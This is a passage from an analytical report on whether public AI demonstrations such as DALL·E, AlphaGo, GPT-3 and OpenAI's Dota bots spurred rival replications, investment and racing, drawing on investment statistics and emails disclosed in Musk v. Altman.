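The dates do not establish whether work on CogView began before or after OpenAI announced DALL·E. CogView's paper appeared more than four months after OpenAI's post. By the rule of thumb used for GPT-3, its training run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 4bn parameters × 960bn tokens). That would take about two weeks on the 512 graphics processors that Ding and colleagues used, running at 30 per cent of maximum speed. They could therefore have started after seeing DALL·E and still finished in time for the paper.

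Their technical choices give their account some support. Large models of this type tend to break down during training because some numbers grow too large for the computer's format. OpenAI allowed the large numbers but stored sensitive values more precisely, whereas Ding's team changed the network to keep the numbers small. However, Ding's team could have devised their solution after reading OpenAI's, which they describe in detail, and researchers get more credit for ideas they had independently.

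If work on the other large text-to-image model that appeared by the middle of 2021 began before OpenAI announced DALL·E, the announcement could not have prompted that project, and the model would have appeared without it. The necessary methods were already public. Researchers had worked for years on generating pictures from captions, and others had combined picture tokens with GPT-style networks before OpenAI's announcement.

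### Copies of a withheld system

Boris Dayma, the engineer behind DALL·E mini, told BBC Science Focus in *Dall-E mini* that when he heard about DALL·E he thought it "was so cool" and wanted to build something similar. Although he gave the interview after his version had become famous, and inventors often tidy up such stories, the team's July 2021 report, Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, already describes the project as an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results.

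DALL·E mini had about 0.4 billion weights, one twenty-seventh as many as DALL·E, and trained for three days on a single cloud machine. The training run would have cost less than $200, and experiments about $1,000 more, but the team got the computing free through an event run by Google and Hugging Face. The team used 15 million captioned images, compared with OpenAI's 250 million, and admitted that OpenAI's pictures were of much higher quality.

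Dayma had a motive to copy DALL·E from January, and the event later gave him the computers and a deadline, so build time does not explain why the copy took six months. The team also avoided most of the work by using networks that others had already trained. These included CLIP, which OpenAI had released while withholding DALL·E, and which improved the copy's results by picking the best 8 of every 128 pictures.

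CLIP also helped to replace the training data that OpenAI had kept private. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, which announced the dataset, Schuhmann (2021) complained that OpenAI had released no DALL·E model, "even through an API". Existing copies still fell far short of the original, and he attributed much of the original's success to the amount of training data. The largest open collections had about 10 million image-caption pairs. LAION's volunteers searched a public archive of the web for pictures with captions and kept the pairs that CLIP scored as a good match. At their fastest, they added 25 million pairs a day using 100 ordinary processor cores and one consumer graphics card. The whole collection took a few months, though at that speed it would have taken about 17 days.

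Schuhmann named both CLIP and DALL·E, so LAION's dataset was a response to both. OpenAI had kept CLIP's 400 million training pairs private, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most attempts to replicate CLIP therefore use LAION's data.

On 31 March 2022, Beaumont (2022) announced LAION-5B, a collection of image-text pairs fourteen times larger than LAION-400M. He pointed out that most newer models that outperformed CLIP and DALL·E had been trained on billions of pairs, and that no collection of that size was openly available. LAION-5B came out six days before DALL·E 2, so it cannot have been a response to that model.

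The Russian state-controlled bank Sber recreated DALL·E at full size. Sergei Markov, who headed the experimental machine-learning department at SberDevices, one of the teams involved, said in Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E* that OpenAI's "cherry-picked yet absolutely stunning examples" had made the model attractive to recreate. "Cherry-picked" is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which did most of the selection with CLIP, but the remark suggests that favourable samples can motivate a competitor who knows they are favourable.

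Sber used 24,256 processor-days of computing, or about seven weeks on 500 processors, and published its code in November 2021, ten months after OpenAI's post. Ten months was ample time to start from nothing, and Sber had a head start because nearly the same team had built a Russian version of GPT-3. The dates are compatible with imitation, and Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*, the description published with the smaller version, confirms it with the phrase "recreating OpenAI's DALL·E". Markov was promoting an open product and wanted his team to compete on equal terms with Google and OpenAI, so openness was probably not his only motive.

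DALL·E mini reached a mass audience almost a year after its launch. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* reports that it took off in early June 2022, after its image quality improved, and was soon generating about 50,000 images a day. Rao, in the magazine Inverse, attributes its popularity largely to easy access. OpenAI had announced DALL·E 2 two months earlier but still limited who could use it. As a result, many people first tried an AI image generator through a volunteer's copy of the original DALL·E.

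### Why Google kept Imagen closed

Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo. Saharia and colleagues give several reasons:

- People could use the model for harassment or misinformation.
- Its training data came largely from the web with little checking. An outside audit of LAION-400M, one of the sources, had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.
- The model tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions with Western gender stereotypes.
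- It drew people less convincingly than other subjects. When judges had to choose the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph, they chose Imagen's 39.5 per cent of the time, and 43.9 per cent when no people were involved.

Google's researchers concluded that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time" and promised to look for a way to allow outside checks without unrestricted access. They did not mention racing or the risk of helping competitors. A fear of competitors would also be hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the model's design, its training settings and the choices that mattered most. Google may also have had commercial or reputational reasons for withholding Imagen, but the decision did more to protect the public than to keep Google's methods from rivals.

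Imagen also benefited from the effort to open up DALL·E, although Google kept Imagen closed too. Google trained it on about 460 million of its own image-text pairs and 400 million from LAION, a group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce systems that OpenAI had withheld. LAION had warned that its collection was uncurated and only for research.

### After Stable Diffusion

Google judged Imagen unfit for public release, partly because of what LAION-400M contained. Three months later, Stability AI gave away Stable Diffusion, a model trained on images from LAION's larger collection. Its underlying method, latent diffusion, dates from December 2021, so DALL·E 2 cannot have prompted it. But Stable Diffusion came out four and a half months after DALL·E 2, long enough for OpenAI's success to have influenced how much Stable Diffusion's developers invested in the model or when they released it. Founders'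 later accounts are weak evidence about this influence, because a company that gives its model away benefits from presenting itself as the answer to a closed competitor. The account given by Midjourney's founder also calls for caution, because the company published no technical paper to check it against.

The open weights let rivals build an image service without paying for their own training run, and users could retrain the model on their own pictures. Outsiders had already adapted Sber's open model, ruDALL-E, on a smaller scale. One developer retrained it to design sneakers, and another contributed code that made it run up to ten times faster. Google and OpenAI could still keep their own models private, but doing so no longer kept good image generation from the public.

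The gap test is of little use for decisions about access, because a company can open a finished model to more users much faster than it can build one. OpenAI offered DALL·E 2 through an API in November 2022, less than three months after Stable Diffusion came out, so it had time to react. But it had begun inviting a million people from its waiting list on 20 July, according to Wikipedia's *DALL-E*, so Stable Diffusion can at most have sped up an expansion that was already under way.

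## Investment figures before and after the demonstrations

On 17 October 2022, eight weeks after releasing Stable Diffusion for free, Stability AI (2022) announced that it had raised $101m. The next day Jasper, which sells AI software for writing marketing copy, closed a $125m round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jasper raises $125M in early-stage funding for its AI-powered content creation smarts* (2022). Both companies' products came directly out of recent demonstrations, so these rounds are about the closest the investment figures come to showing a response to them. Together the rounds made up a quarter of 1 per cent of that year's private investment in AI, which was lower than the previous year's.

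The two rounds also had different implications for a race, because Stability AI competed with OpenAI whereas Jasper was its customer. According to the newsletter article *Generating Investment*, Jasper's product ran on GPT-3 and had over 70,000 paying users. Some of the money investors gave Jasper would therefore have gone to OpenAI. Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $580m in 2022, more than twice as much as Stability AI and Jasper combined.

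### Private investment by year

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes yearly figures for private investment in AI companies. The figures below come from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023).

| Year | Private AI investment | Change on previous year | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $13.4bn | | |
| 2016 | $17.1bn | +28% | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March) |
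| 2017 | $25.7bn | +50% | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie (May) |
| 2018 | $43.1bn | +68% | |
| 2019 | $55.1bn | +28% | GPT-2 (February) |
| 2020 | $61.6bn | +12% | GPT-3 (May) |
| 2021 | $125.4bn | +103% | DALL·E (January) |
| 2022 | $91.9bn | −27% | DALL·E 2 (April), Stable Diffusion (August) |

Investment growth sped up after AlphaGo's win in Seoul, but it had been even faster before. Stanford HAI puts the 2022 total at 18 times that of 2013, which implies about $5.1bn for 2013. From 2013 to 2015, investment grew an average of about 62 per cent a year, compared with 48 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018.

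Investment doubled in 2021, the year after GPT-3's release, and fell in 2022, when DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion came out. The timing alone does not show that GPT-3 caused the increase, since the same reasoning would imply that the two image models caused the fall.

GPT-3 came out during the pandemic, which affected where investors put their money much more than GPT-3 did. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) found that investment in AI for drug discovery reached $13.8bn in 2020, 4.5 times the 2019 figure. That increase was more than $10bn, while total AI investment rose by less than $4bn, so combined investment in all other uses of AI must have fallen.

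The doubling of investment in 2021 also had little to do with language models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists $12.2bn for data management and cloud computing, $11.3bn for medicine and $10.3bn for financial technology that year. The category closest to GPT-3, language processing and customer support, received about $4bn, or 4 per cent of the total. The number of funding rounds of $500m or more rose from 4 to 15, while the number of companies receiving their first funding fell from 762 to 746. Investors seem to have been putting more money into companies they already knew, since a rush into a newly proven technology would probably have brought in more new companies.

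Even a strong response to GPT-3 would hardly show in these totals. Cottier's central estimate of the cost of all the computing behind GPT-3 was $49m. If ten rivals had each spent that much, they would have added $490m, about 0.4 per cent of the 2021 figure. The series would also have missed most of this spending, because it leaves out what large technology companies spend internally (Our World in Data, *External funding for privately held generative AI companies*, 2026). It therefore excludes DeepMind's work on Gopher and Google's on PaLM.

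### China's boom of 2017

The most striking change after AlphaGo was in China. *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms* (Ouyang, 2018) reported that China received 11.3 per cent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2016. In 2017, Chinese firms received 48 per cent and American firms 38 per cent, according to calculations by CB Insights, a company that tracks start-ups, cited in MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year*. The increase came in the year of the Wuzhen match and the State Council's plan, so its timing fits the idea of a "Sputnik moment".

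*Tracking AI Investment*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that China's AI market roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 and then fell back to near its 2015 level. *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, written by a CSET researcher and published by Brookings, adds that the boom was consistent with broader trends in China's technology sector. Investors in Chinese food-delivery or payment apps had no reason to care about Go, so if money for AI and money for other technology rose together, the most likely explanation is something that affected both.

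Some of the companies that benefited also had little to do with AlphaGo. Synced's *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* (2018) describes a series of huge funding rounds, many of them in computer vision. The largest went to the face-recognition company Face++, whose technology owed far more to AlexNet than to AlphaGo.

In CSET's figures for other countries, investment doesn't track the size of the audience for the match either. Between 2015 and 2019, disclosed investment grew by 71 per cent in China, 194 per cent in the United States and 1,109 per cent in Israel. South Korea, where AlphaGo attracted the most attention, was not among the ten largest markets in 2019, though investment there may still have grown quickly from a low base.

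Estimates of the size and timing of China's boom differ. According to Science|Business' *Total estimated investments in AI start-ups ($ billion), 2011-2017*, the OECD estimated that China's share rose from 3 per cent in 2015 to 36 per cent in 2017, rather than to 48 per cent. CSET reports that investment fell sharply after 2017, whereas Stanford HAI described 2018 as an exceptionally high year in its 2021 edition. For 2022, Stanford HAI counted $13.4bn of investment in China, or 15 per cent of the world total, and $47.4bn in the United States.

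Private funding is a poor measure of any response by the Chinese state. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put $184bn into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put in $132bn between 2013 and 2025.

### Why investment was rising anyway

Investors had been moving into AI since at least 2012, the year of AlexNet, as neural networks began to do useful work. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, reports OECD estimates that AI's share of the world's venture capital (money for young companies) rose from about 3 per cent in 2012 to 15 per cent in 2016 and just over 21 per cent in 2020. A share is more informative than a total here because a boom that lifted all start-ups equally would not change it. AI's share rose by about 12 percentage points in the four years that ended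 with AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol and by about 6 in the next four.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* reports that investment in AI start-ups accelerated in 2016, around the time of the AlphaGo match, after five years of steady increases, and then doubled to $16bn in 2017. But self-driving cars explain a good part of the increase. They received less than 5 per cent of the money until 2015 and 23 per cent in 2017, according to MLex's *AI investment increasingly going to self-driving vehicle startups, OECD report says* (2019). If their share was still 5 per cent in 2016, they account for about $3.3bn of the $8bn rise in 2017. AlphaGo may have made some car investors more confident in neural networks, though the cars' performance on the road was more relevant evidence.

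Computing was also getting cheaper, which made larger models more affordable regardless of what rivals had demonstrated. Stanford HAI estimates that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train and that PaLM, three years later, cost $8m. PaLM therefore cost 160 times as much, but it had 360 times as many weights. By the rule of thumb used for GPT-3, PaLM needed at least 360 times the computation if it was trained on at least as much text as GPT-2. On these figures, the price of a calculation fell by more than half. The estimates are rough, and Salesforce's higher figure for GPT-2 would imply a much steeper fall. Comparing two models also cannot show whether training compute began to grow faster after GPT-3, which came between them.

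Interest rates were low for most of the decade, so investors looking for better returns had a reason to back risky companies. When rates rose in 2022, AI investment dropped. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024) warns that rates and market sentiment can move the figures independently of developments in AI. Ray Perrault, who co-directs the AI Index, told IEEE Spectrum that start-up investment as a whole had fallen in 2022, and that his team had not been able to determine whether AI investment fell by more or less than the rest. Without that comparison, the AI Index cannot show whether the image generators of 2022 attracted extra investment.

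### Totals that change after the fact

Stanford HAI's totals for past years have risen a good deal from one edition to the next.

| Year of investment | 2021 edition | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $36.6bn | $43.1bn | $43.1bn |
| 2019 | $38.7bn | $55.1bn | $58.2bn |
| 2020 | $42.2bn | $61.6bn | $73.8bn |
| 2021 | | $125.4bn | $145.4bn |
| 2022 | | $91.9bn | $113.0bn |

Investment growth in 2019 was under 6 per cent in the 2021 edition and 28 per cent in the 2023 edition. Anyone looking for an effect of GPT-2 would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which edition they used. The revisions are also larger than most plausible effects. If AlphaGo had brought in an extra $3bn in 2018, that would have been less than half the difference between the first two columns for that year.

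Part of the reason is that Quid, which supplies the data, keeps adding companies to its database. It covered over 6 million for the 2022 edition and over 8 million for the 2023 edition. Stanford HAI also raised the minimum funding a start-up needed to be included, from $400,000 in the 2021 edition to $1.5 million in the 2022 edition, which by itself would lower the totals.

The definition of an AI company is even looser. The largest private AI investment of 2022 in Stanford HAI's list was $2.5bn for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, more than ten times what Stability AI and Jasper raised together. CSET calls any such definition inherently subjective and says hype about AI adds to the uncertainty. According to the OECD's *Preqin data*, the OECD identifies AI start-ups partly by searching their business descriptions for keywords such as "artificial intelligence". A software company can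 therefore raise the recorded total by adding "AI" to its description before its next funding round, much as Korean grant applicants did with their projects.

### Budgets announced twice

Government announcements can exaggerate a response even more. Suppose a ministry already plans to spend $100m a year on AI. After a famous demonstration, it announces a five-year programme worth $600m, or $120m a year. One year later, it replaces this with a new five-year programme worth $700m, or $140m a year. The announcements add up to $1.3bn, but the ministry spends $820m over the six years, of which it would have spent $600m anyway. The new money is therefore $220m, about a sixth of the announced total. South Korea's trillion won was less exaggerated, since roughly a quarter of it was new.

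Forecasts of a rival's budget can be just as misleading. A speaker at a US Air Force event predicted that China would spend at least $70bn on AI by 2020. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, CSET's researchers later concluded that China was probably spending far less, although they had little reliable data. If American officials raised their own budgets because of the higher figure, they were reacting more to a mistaken estimate than to anything China had demonstrated.

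### What a sound test would need

A convincing test would compare companies that a demonstration should affect with similar companies that it should not, over a period short enough to exclude most other news. For GPT-3, the test might compare start-ups working on language with software start-ups of the same age and country that did not use AI. Suppose the language companies raised $300m in the six months before the GPT-3 paper and $500m in the six months after, while funding for the others rose from $1bn to $1.3bn. Without GPT-3, funding for the language companies might also have risen by 30 per cent, to $390m. On that assumption, the estimated effect of GPT-3 is $110m of the $200m increase.

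The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the demonstration, which a researcher can partly check by comparing their growth in earlier years. It also fails if the demonstration affects the comparison group. If investors moved $50m from other software into language, the comparison would count both the gain and the loss, and so overstate the new investment. Investors also negotiate for weeks or months before they announce a round, so a deal made public in June 2020 may date from before the GPT-3 paper.

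The published figures allow only a crude comparison of investment before and after the demonstrations. According to VentureBeat (2018), the AI Index found that funding for AI start-ups had grown 4.5 times while funding for other sectors had doubled. But MIT Sloan dates the growth from 2013, three years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so it may also reflect self-driving cars, better chips and other advances of the period.

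Share prices allow much narrower windows, because they change within minutes of any news. To study ChatGPT's launch in this way, a researcher would first work out from earlier months how each company's shares usually moved with the market, and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

for the days after 30 November 2022. If shares in companies that a chatbot could help or harm moved abnormally and others did not, the launch is the likely reason, provided no other news hit the same companies that week.

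Such a study would measure what investors expected companies to earn, not what rivals spent. A competitor's shares might even fall because investors expected it to spend heavily on catching up. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and DeepMind was a small part of Google's parent company, whose share price would barely change in response to a larger budget for language models. A test of rivals' spending would need monthly budgets for each project, which companies seldom publish.

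## Letters, testimony and interviews on why labs sought publicity

Companies rarely explain publicly why they want attention, but a lawsuit revealed much of OpenAI's reasoning. Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund the lab, sued it in February 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes thousands of pages of evidence from the case, including sworn testimony by the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's founders wanted publicity mainly to recruit researchers and raise money. They also discussed the dangers of openness, but expected most of those dangers to matter later.

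The trial opened in California on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and calls the verdict essentially a technicality. The jurors therefore did not decide whose history of OpenAI was true, although the judge had said that the trial depended on whom they believed (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

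### Recruiting researchers

OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015. Three days earlier, Musk had told Altman in an email that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent" (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). OpenAI needed something other than pay to attract researchers because it paid less than its competitors. It first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25m. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make all the founding researchers large counter-offers, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000. These details come from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.

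On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world less safe. He had seen interviews in which OpenAI's founders praised open-source AI. He linked to an essay about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI very quickly becomes far more capable than people. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

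Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, answered within an hour. Sutskever accepted that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

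OpenAI told the public that it might later withhold some research, but not that it was being open to help with recruitment. When a *Wired* fact-checker asked that March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, co-founder Greg Brockman drafted a reply that did not mention recruitment. In it, he called giving everything away the best approach in the short term and said OpenAI might later hold back a dangerous technology.

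Musk made the same case for a striking result that Sutskever had made for research papers. On 19 February 2016 he asked for something significant within six to nine months, enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". Sutskever thought the lab could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a field-changing one would take longer.

Musk made his request 23 days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was obviously making major progress, and he told Brockman to offer recruits more money. AlphaGo may have contributed to his alarm, but neither email mentions it in its published form. Musk had feared DeepMind before the announcement. In November 2015 he compared its approach to the ring that rules all the others in *The Lord of the Rings*.

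### Dota and the search for computing power

Musk also used publicity to make OpenAI look richer than it was. Before the launch, he proposed announcing a $1bn funding commitment because a figure like $100m would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. According to The Verge, OpenAI's tax returns list revenue, mostly from donations, of about $13m for 2016 and $33m for 2017, which together is less than 5% of $1bn.

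OpenAI's best argument for more money was its work on Dota 2, a video game with an annual world championship. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI needed to have the best AI results each year and to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, with equipment costing up to $12m. The next day, Brockman reported that Musk had agreed to unveil an AI that played one-on-one Dota around the time of the championship, and had suggested a match against the best player on the winning team.

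OpenAI's Dota program won its public match on 11 August 2017. That evening Musk called a meeting about the "next step for OpenAI" and referred to "the triggering event", presumably the win. By the end of August, Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise well over $100m for a new for-profit company. They had been discussing such a company since at least July, and the win gave them a good moment to act on the idea.

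OpenAI also presented the win to Microsoft, which already supplied it with cheap cloud computing. The table lists the requests and their outcomes, as reported by GeekWire and in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*.

| Date | What OpenAI wanted from Microsoft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | Computing worth $60m at list price, for $10m | Microsoft agreed |
| June 2017 | 10,000 servers for Dota | Accounts differ |
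| August 2017 | Computing worth about $300m at list price, for team Dota | Microsoft refused |
| By early 2018 | Another $35m–50m in computing credits, in return for sharing technology with Xbox | Xbox was interested but would not pay |
| July 2019 | An investment | Microsoft invested $1bn |

Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that team Dota would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Microsoft's managers calculated that the deal would cost them about $150m more than the existing contract. Jason Zander, one of the managers, thought that attention from Altman and Musk would help sell Microsoft's cloud service, and he was willing to count a reasonable loss as a marketing expense. But he reported that Microsoft's publicity staff did not want to support "machines beating humans", which was what OpenAI was offering. OpenAI eventually took the Dota project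 to Google.

In January 2018 Nadella raised the subject again because Musk was telling people OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in AGI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was highly sceptical and thought Microsoft had gained little publicity from the partnership so far. He conceded that OpenAI was quickly building credibility among AI researchers.

### What changed Microsoft's mind

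Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, three months after OpenAI's team of Dota programs beat the world champions. An email that Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote on 12 June suggests that language models prompted the investment, rather than the Dota win, as the timing might imply. In the email, published by Internal Tech Emails as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2024), he recalls having been dismissive while the leading labs competed over the "most impressive game-playing stunt". He began to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure behind those projects to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He then examined how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models and "got very, very worried".

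Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Dota therefore contributed at most indirectly, by giving OpenAI a reason to build computing systems that later proved useful for language.

Microsoft and OpenAI were already talking before this exchange, which Fortune (2024) writes would ultimately kick-start Microsoft's investment in AI. On 17 December 2018, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing, quoted by Heath, that Scott had described OpenAI's planned investment structure to Nadella in November 2018, after a dinner with Altman. GPT-2's public announcement in February 2019 came too late to have started these talks, although Altman may have shown Microsoft earlier results in private.

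The dates are also relevant to the accusation that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to get attention. OpenAI announced its new profit-making arm on 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after it announced GPT-2. By then it was discussing an investment of several billion dollars, so it had an obvious use for the publicity. However, none of the published emails mentions GPT-2's release as part of the fundraising.

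### Scientific credit and proof

In January 2018 Musk saw a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, 83 of them from Google, and concluded that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He preferred to compare working systems, and counted only two major demonstrations in the previous five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota player. He wanted "public demonstrations" to be part of the software team's work for the next three years, alongside algorithms and safety.

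Brockman also treated Dota and AlphaGo as proof that programs could become very capable by playing against themselves, a method OpenAI then considered a credible path to AGI. In the same email, he told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that many of these people wanted to invest. OpenAI therefore had a financial interest in making others expect AGI sooner, whether or not this also sped up its rivals.

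OpenAI still cared about credit for its methods. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles, and that DeepMind's papers explicitly acknowledged this. He listed it among OpenAI's achievements, though OpenAI's published work had also helped the competitor Musk most feared.

### Why DeepMind played in public

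DeepMind's motives for staging Go matches are harder to establish, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI and the published exhibits contain little from inside DeepMind apart from Hassabis's email. DeepMind's actions give some clues. It could already claim scientific credit for beating Fan Hui, so it did not need the Seoul match for that. But Fan Hui was much weaker than Lee Sedol, and only a match against one of the best players could answer people who doubted that a program would reach that level. A public match was especially convincing because DeepMind could have lost it.

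DeepMind kept AlphaGo out of computer tournaments, which also suggests that it wanted an audience beyond other Go programmers. Improving Google's standing in China, which blocked its search engine, is a plausible motive for the Wuzhen match, but the evidence is circumstantial. Hassabis and Silver had welcomed the idea of others building on AlphaGo, so they were at least comfortable with imitation in Go.

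Competitors are poor sources on one another's motives. Brockman wrote that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Harry Shum, then Microsoft's head of AI research, guessed that Altman's enthusiasm for beating human champions was "perhaps motivated by DeepMind". Neither offered evidence, but both readily assumed that labs sought attention because a rival had it.

### Norms, policy and customers

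Another guess at Microsoft was that OpenAI wanted to influence policy. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, suspected that the Dota matches were meant to show how AI could "crush humans" because Musk wanted people to worry about its power. Musk did regard AI as a serious threat, but the emails planning the matches are about players, computers and timing, not public alarm.

Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI should give governments unbiased advice and keep other developers "honest and open" by setting an example. He had already shown the limits of that aim in May 2016, when he planned to reassure Google's policy staff that he had no objection to proprietary work and that OpenAI might earn money from AI one day. The staff had wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong.

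Winning customers became a motive later. When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, its draft announcement said it would focus on new technologies rather than commercial products. By 2022 the most frequently cited goal inside the company was $100m in revenue, according to notes made at the time by Mira Murati, then a vice-president. GeekWire reports that Altman had told employees they needed to reach this figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10bn.

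Heath quotes text messages from that year in which Murati and Sutskever discussed releases. Murati wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition. Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source releases would not go far enough to "really hurt" Stability AI. But Murati objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks in response to hearing that Stability AI was about to give away a similar model.

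OpenAI could also demonstrate its systems to investors without telling the public. In August 2022, Altman showed an unreleased model to Bill Gates, Nadella and several researchers over dinner at Gates's house, according to a draft of a book by Nadella. That October, Brockman planned a demonstration for another potential investor and wanted to ask him not to fund competing developers of large models. Private demonstrations can raise money without alerting every rival, but they are a poor way to reach thousands of customers or potential recruits.

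### Objections inside OpenAI's circle

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI in 2017 for Musk's car company, Tesla, gave the clearest warning that openness could help a competitor. On 31 January 2018 he told Musk that a lab too poor to compete with Google might be "making things worse" by publishing, because Google could copy any advance almost immediately and apply it on a larger scale. He proposed more funding, preferably from Tesla. The same night, Brockman proposed a major expansion of OpenAI.

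In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported after a conversation with Altman that the lab's Dota programs had improved sharply. This progress made some people at OpenAI fear that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. OpenAI published its Charter, which warned about a competitive race, that same month, and publicly unveiled its Dota team two months later. In December Altman was nevertheless planning a final Dota tournament with a large cash prize, followed by demonstrations of a robot hand.

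OpenAI chose publicity partly because its founders thought somebody would build AGI whatever they did. In May 2015, before the lab existed, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop AI from being developed, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first. On this view, publicity could do little harm by speeding up what was coming anyway, while obscurity might leave DeepMind without a serious competitor. The argument is weaker if publicity also makes DeepMind work faster. Nobody in *OpenAI Email Archives* objects to the Dota matches for that reason, though the archive contains some redactions.

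Attention brought immediate benefits, whereas Sutskever had assigned the danger to a later stage without saying how OpenAI would know when that stage had arrived. His own forecasts left little time before then, since in July 2017 he thought AGI might be possible in six to eight years if computers improved as he expected.

On 21 July 2017, the day after China's State Council released its AI plan, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about it. He wrote that China would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed adding a for-profit company in 2018 and later turning the work into a government project. OpenAI's founders were already considering a company, so the Chinese plan at most strengthened their case for one.

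### Emails, testimony and later accounts

Emails from the time are the best of this evidence, because their writers did not yet know which projects would succeed. But the writers often had a reason to promote their work. Sutskever sent his reports on Dota to the lab's main donor, and Altman praised the project to a company he was asking for $300m worth of computing. Important conversations are also missing from the emails. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email.

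Both sides in the lawsuit chose which documents to publish. GeekWire notes that one large batch was a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, while OpenAI's chronology emphasises his demands for control. Sutskever's 2016 email is more trustworthy than most because it does not depend on one side's selection. OpenAI published it in March 2024 to show that Musk had accepted less openness (Fortune, 2024), and it later became a trial exhibit. Neither side had much to gain from its remark about recruitment, because the dispute was about whether OpenAI had promised to stay open.

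The original emails matter because later summaries can overstate what was agreed, as one did with the June 2017 request for computing. According to a court document quoted by PC Gamer, Musk called Nadella to ask for more discounted computing for Dota and "Nadella agreed". In his own email after the call, Musk wrote only that Nadella would discuss it with his staff and that there was "a good chance" Microsoft would do it. Nadella may still have approved a smaller amount before Microsoft refused the large request in August.

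Testimony given years later tends to favour the witness. Brockman had asked in his diary what would get him to $1bn. When Musk's lawyers questioned him about it in 2025, he said his main motive had been the mission, though he admitted money had also mattered. Nadella testified that he and Scott invested in OpenAI because they considered its work on language models more promising than the alternatives. By then the investment had made that judgement look far-sighted. In a 2019 email, Scott gave more weight to the fear of falling behind Google, although both reasons could be true.

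These sources can establish what OpenAI's leaders hoped to gain from demonstrations, but those hopes don't prove that the demonstrations impressed people. Altman expected Dota to win over Microsoft in 2017, but Microsoft turned him down. The lawsuit revealed how Microsoft's managers reacted only because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and a co-defendant. Neither side in the lawsuit had a reason to publish what DeepMind's managers wrote to one another after the Dota matches, GPT-2 or GPT-3.

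## Results that labs delayed or withheld for fear of a race

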